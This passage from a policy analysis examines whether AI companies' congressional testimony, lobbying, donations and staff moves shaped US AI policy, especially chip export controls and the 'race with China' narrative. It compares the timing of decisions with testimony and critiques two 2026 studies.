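| A tenth of American compute, with distillation that saves two thirds of the compute | about 6 |
| Half as much compute as before, with the same distillation | about 10 |
| Half as much compute as before, no copying | about 16 |

The second row is close to the gap that researchers measure, though this is partly luck, since the growth rate is an assumption. The last row is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic says America could reach by closing the loopholes. In this example, stopping distillation adds about six months to the lead, and halving China's compute adds less than four. A government that wants a longer lead should worry about how companies protect their models at least as much as about chips.

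Both would be hard. A Chinese laboratory doesn't need many outputs, and it can collect them through other people's accounts. According to Epoch AI, developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A longer lead might not last if the controls made China's chip industry grow faster, though nobody has shown that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

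Faster permits for data centres could also extend America's lead, by increasing its own compute rather than reducing China's as chip controls do. Doubling American compute would add 3.6 months to the lead in the example, but only if the companies used all of the new capacity to develop frontier AI, and much of it will go to serving customers.

Lighter regulation is the request least connected to America's lead in AI. Complying with California's and New York's rules takes the largest developers some staff time but doesn't delay them by months, and few American lawmakers are proposing the kind of licensing that might cause long delays.

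Skilled immigration may be the most underrated of the companies' requests. Altman and Su both asked for it in May 2025, and Brockman had made a similar point in 2016. Companies can raise salaries themselves, but they need the government to issue visas. When a researcher moves from Beijing to San Francisco, the United States gains a researcher and China loses one. Epoch AI writes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

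## Does testimony change policy or follow it?

The government has done many of the things that AI companies asked Congress for, but that doesn't show their testimony was the cause. Officials may have wanted the policy already, or a company may have persuaded them in private. A company may also ask for what it expects to get anyway. Two studies from 2026 come closest to separating these explanations, though neither measures how much a hearing changed a law.

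### Leach's study of six hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including those at which Altman, Amodei, Dally and Smith testified. In about 15 hours of testimony, Leach found three beliefs that company witnesses often expressed and senators accepted. The first two are that AI will bring tremendous benefits and that nobody can stop it. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism".

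Leach defines AI nationalism as the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. This is broader than the race argument, which Dally made when he told senators to preserve America's lead. Leach also includes Christina Montgomery of IBM, who asked for "precision regulation" that would not hinder innovation, in a passage that mentions no other country.

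Leach first sorted the witnesses by employer and by the interest they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme. This is a reasonable way to find recurring ideas in a long transcript, but Leach gives selected quotations instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether three senators or fifteen held a belief. Leach also did all the coding alone and reports no check on whether a second reader would have grouped the passages similarly. Because Leach was looking for framings that favour the industry, exchanges in which senators resisted them may have received less attention. The study does not compare the testimony with any bill.

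Leach writes in one place that 21 people testified and in another that ten of sixteen participants came from industry. The appendix lists 21 names. Leach labels eight of them as technology industry only and two professors, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as both academia and industry, which makes ten, or just under half. Counting Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and Helen Toner and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI, brings the total to 13. But Toner had voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and Saunders had left over safety concerns, so those two did not really represent the industry.

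The order of the quotations is a bigger problem for Leach's claim that senators took up the link between AI and American values after industry witnesses had laid it out. In the examples about foreign rivals, a senator spoke first. Chris Coons, a Democrat, said at the first hearing, in May 2023, that China wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values. The two company witnesses Leach quotes on the subject testified later, Dally at the third hearing and Rijul Gupta of the deepfake detection company DeepMedia at the fifth. Leach wrongly places Dally's remark at the first hearing, which hides the problem. Similarly, Senator Cory Booker said in May that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, four months before Dally used the same image.

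Altman mentioned China at the first hearing, so Coons may have been responding to him. But the quotations are just as consistent with witnesses and senators having read the same news coverage.

The best example of a senator following a witness begins in May, when Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. In July Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, had less success. At the hearing where they testified, Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause was going to happen.

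### Who promoted the race story

*When the Chips are Down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2026) traces who promoted the story of a race with China from 2017 to 2025, and for what purpose. In a companion article for Transformer, Liu gives a history of the main cases, comparing what executives said with the policies they wanted, the contracts they won and the jobs their associates took in government.

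The account starts with China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that presented the contest as equal to the space race. Technology companies then used the story to oppose regulation, and Palantir and Scale AI used it to argue for more military spending on AI. Under Biden it was used to justify chip controls, and under Trump it has been used to justify chip exports, faster construction and lighter rules.

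Alexandr Wang attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. OpenAI's submission to the White House two months later mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal.

Liu grants that some people who tell the story of national competition are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and that not everyone who used it stood to make money. Biden's chip controls cost Nvidia sales, and Liu says the people who shaped them came largely from research centres and foundations. Anthropic and Nvidia also wanted opposite policies on chips.

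That disagreement makes influence harder to prove. If two companies use the race argument to ask for opposite things, the government will nearly always do something that one of them wanted, and that company will seem to have influenced the decision. Liu is careful about this in places, writing that a group of executives, investors and foundations "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking.

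Invoking China often helps a proposal in Washington, but it doesn't guarantee that it passes. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, told Liu it was "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything would get it done. But by the time Liu's article appeared in 2026, the Senate had already rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, even though its supporters had warned about China.

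Transformer discloses several funding links. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the journalism centre that employed Liu. Shakeel Hashim, who co-wrote the paper with Liu, edits Transformer. Coefficient Giving once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. It also funded two of the research organisations that Liu names as influences on Biden's policy. Liu criticises that network openly, which is somewhat reassuring, but readers still have reason to check whether the article is as hard on Anthropic as it is on Nvidia.

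The article's dates also need checking. It includes model weights in the export controls of October 2022, but Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* says the diffusion rule of January 2025 would have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

The paper is also not independent of other criticism of the AI race narrative. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave had warned about AI race rhetoric in 2018, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh for its claim that American actors largely constructed the narrative.

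### Which came first?

A hearing can't cause a decision that officials have already made, so the dates rule out some claims of influence.

| Decision | Testimony on the subject | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| First chip controls, October 2022 | Amodei asks for a secure chip supply chain, July 2023 | Decision, by nine months |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework, September 2023 | Altman proposes licensing, May 2023 | Testimony, by about four months |
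| Tighter chip controls, October 2023 | Dally denies that any country has a chokepoint, September 2023 | Testimony, by about a month |
| Withdrawal of the diffusion rule, confirmed 7 May 2025 | Four executives welcome a change, 8 May 2025 | Decision, by a day |
| Senate vote to remove the moratorium on state laws, 1 July 2025 | The same executives favour federal rules, 8 May 2025 | Testimony, by almost eight weeks |
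| Tim Scott's approval of the chip measures, 3 December 2026 | Huang testifies to Scott's committee, the same day | Decision, shortly before |

The diffusion rule is the simplest case of testimony following policy. On Wednesday 7 May 2025, a Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that the administration planned to rescind the rule. Altman, Su, Intrator and Smith testified the next morning. Su asked for simple rules, but Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that Commerce had already promised "a much simpler rule".

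The companies may well have influenced the decision earlier. Axios reported that Nvidia and other chip companies had fought the caps in Biden's last weeks, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were lobbying to loosen their own limits before Trump's visit the following week. AP News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) described the withdrawal as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries.

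The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that American companies can use the arms race story to win patronage from foreign governments as well as their own. The Gulf states' involvement fits that point, but it also makes it impossible to tell how much credit Nvidia deserves, because Nvidia wanted the caps gone, the Gulf monarchies wanted the chips, and Trump was about to visit the Gulf to make deals.

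Nvidia's record elsewhere shows that a large company can lose. BIS restricted its sales to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, a month after Dally had testified. On the day the government confirmed the end of the diffusion rule, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Nvidia still faced tight controls, including a $5.5 billion charge over its China sales. (The charge came to $4.5 billion in the end.)

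Anthropic has also failed to prevent a policy it opposed. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes its CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying in September 2025 that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Three months later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

The licensing framework is the best evidence that testimony can influence policy. Altman asked for licences in May 2023, and Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included them in September, after holding two hearings on AI. But Congress never passed it, and by 2025 Altman no longer supported licensing.

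The moratorium is close to the opposite case. Cruz championed it and chaired a hearing at which every witness came from industry and wanted the federal government to take the lead on rules. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz in the majority. The hearing may have strengthened support among senators who already agreed with him, but there is no sign that it persuaded the others.

As early as the first AI hearing, in November 2016, Cruz warned of losing leadership to China and Russia. He did so in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) reports that other members echoed him and that the panel agreed America must not cede its lead. Senate witnesses normally file their statements in advance, so Cruz's staff could have read Brockman's list of foreign competitors,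 but Cruz cited a newspaper as his source.

He had also chosen the panel. The Office of Sen. Ted Cruz lists five invited witnesses, and only Brockman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked for AI developers. The others came from a NASA laboratory, a cancer centre and Carnegie Mellon University. Universities can use the race argument too. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* reports that Andrew Moore, the Carnegie Mellon dean, said the US should take control of the technology and become a leader in it. He also complained that colleagues working on prosthetic hands struggled to get research money.

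After Altman testified in 2025 that America's lead was small, Cruz told Fox News Digital that losing to China would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). Cruz had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race" before Altman testified. Testimony may be most useful to a chair as expert support for something the chair already wants to do.

A hearing can also change what the witness does. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies three days before Huang's testimony in December 2026. The smuggling scandal might have forced that announcement anyway, but facing the senators without it would have been awkward for Huang.

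### Other ways to reach officials

Companies can also make the race argument to officials outside hearings, through lobbyists, donors or the officials' former colleagues. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* offers a framework for identifying how the industry influences regulation. Abeba Birhane, who led the research, says in Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* that companies frequently argue that red tape harms the national interest.

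#### Lobbying

Lobbyists can visit committee members' offices all year, while even a chief executive who testifies every year spends only a few hours in front of a committee. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists.

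These totals are a poor guide to influence over AI policy, because Meta and Alphabet also lobby on privacy, competition and much else. Anthropic's figure is easier to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that export controls were one of its main subjects. Its lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. In November BIS restricted remote access to chips, and by early December negotiators had agreed to include several chip measures in the defence bill. Both moves resemble what Anthropic wanted, but the Megaspeed scandal broke between the reported lobbying and these moves, and might have led to them even if Anthropic had spent nothing.

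Lobbying can also follow policy. Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links that quarter's rise in spending to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation. If companies spend most when they expect to lose, a simple comparison of spending and policy outcomes could make lobbying look useless or even harmful to them.

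#### Donations and elections

Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund, and Altman and Palantir's Alex Karp gave the same amount personally. Transformer reports that the fund raised a record $239 million. A gift of less than half a percent of that total probably doesn't buy a decision, but it may help a chief executive get a meeting. The administration restricted Nvidia's H20 in April despite the company's gift, then reversed the restriction in July without a hearing, after Huang had lobbied the president in person.

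Super PACs threaten politicians as well as help them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A politician who fears such spending might vote as the companies wish without believing their claims about China. One of these super PACs, Leading the Future, began in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Its founders may have planned it earlier, but the timing suggests they did not think arguments were enough.

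#### People who move between companies and government

Transformer cites reporting by *WIRED* that traces the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. One was Tarun Chhabra, who became a White House technology adviser and later joined Anthropic. In 2025, about three years after he worked on the controls, he testified to Congress for the company about the importance of restricting chips.

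Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan have ties to other companies. Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Their former employers may have influenced them, but Trump may also have hired them because they already agreed with him. Kratsios worked in the first Trump White House before he joined Scale.

#### Written comments and private briefings

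In early 2025 the White House invited written proposals for its AI Action Plan. Abiri found that the major companies' responses had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. These comments went straight to the officials preparing the plan, so they are more likely to have influenced it than the executives' Senate testimony in May. But Vice President Vance had already warned a summit in Paris in February that "hostile foreign adversaries" were weaponising AI, so the companies were partly repeating the administration's own language.

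Private briefings leave the least evidence. The only source for Altman's claim in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" is the *New Yorker*'s later reporting, which Transformer summarises. If the account is right, Altman made an extreme version of the race argument to intelligence officials a year before OpenAI's Clark and Brockman gave Congress written statements that named no rival country. Someone who studied only OpenAI's testimony would conclude that the company adopted the race argument late. The briefing doesn't seem to have won OpenAI the government money it wanted.

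### What evidence would show that testimony caused a policy?

Researchers would need to know what officials intended before a hearing. The best evidence would be two drafts of a bill, one from the week before the hearing and one from the week after, with the later draft including a change that only a witness had requested. Emails or notes in which staff cited the testimony as their reason for a change would also help. Researchers can request records from BIS under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act doesn't cover Congress, so much of this evidence may come out only in memoirs and interviews.

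Statistical comparisons of votes can't show much about the effect of testimony, because nearly everyone voted the same way. The Senate split 99 to 1 on the moratorium, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22. With so few dissenting votes, members who attended a hearing can't have voted very differently from similar members who did not.

Another approach would be to list every request that companies have made to Congress and check whether those that cited China succeeded more often. That would be worth doing, but it could easily mislead. These are invented figures for 40 requests:

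| | Cited China | Adopted | Did not cite China | Adopted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White House already in favour | 12 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| White House not in favour | 8 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| All requests | 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

In this example, citing China has no effect on whether a request succeeds. Three quarters of requests succeeded when the White House was already in favour and one in eight when it wasn't, whether or not they cited China. Requests that cited China succeeded more often overall, 50 percent of the time compared with 25 percent, only because companies cited China more often when they asked for something the White House already wanted.

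Leach describes a study of privacy hearings that comes closer to the research needed on AI testimony. The legal scholar Ari Waldman looked at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. At every one, executives presented privacy as a matter of individuals' control over their own data. Waldman also found that the Federal Trade Commission's guidance frequently adopted the industry's own practices. He thus traced the companies' influence from the hearings to an agency's documents, though the companies could also have persuaded the commission directly. Nobody has yet done the same for the race argument, for instance by comparing successive drafts of the chip bills with what Amodei, Dally and Huang told the Senate.
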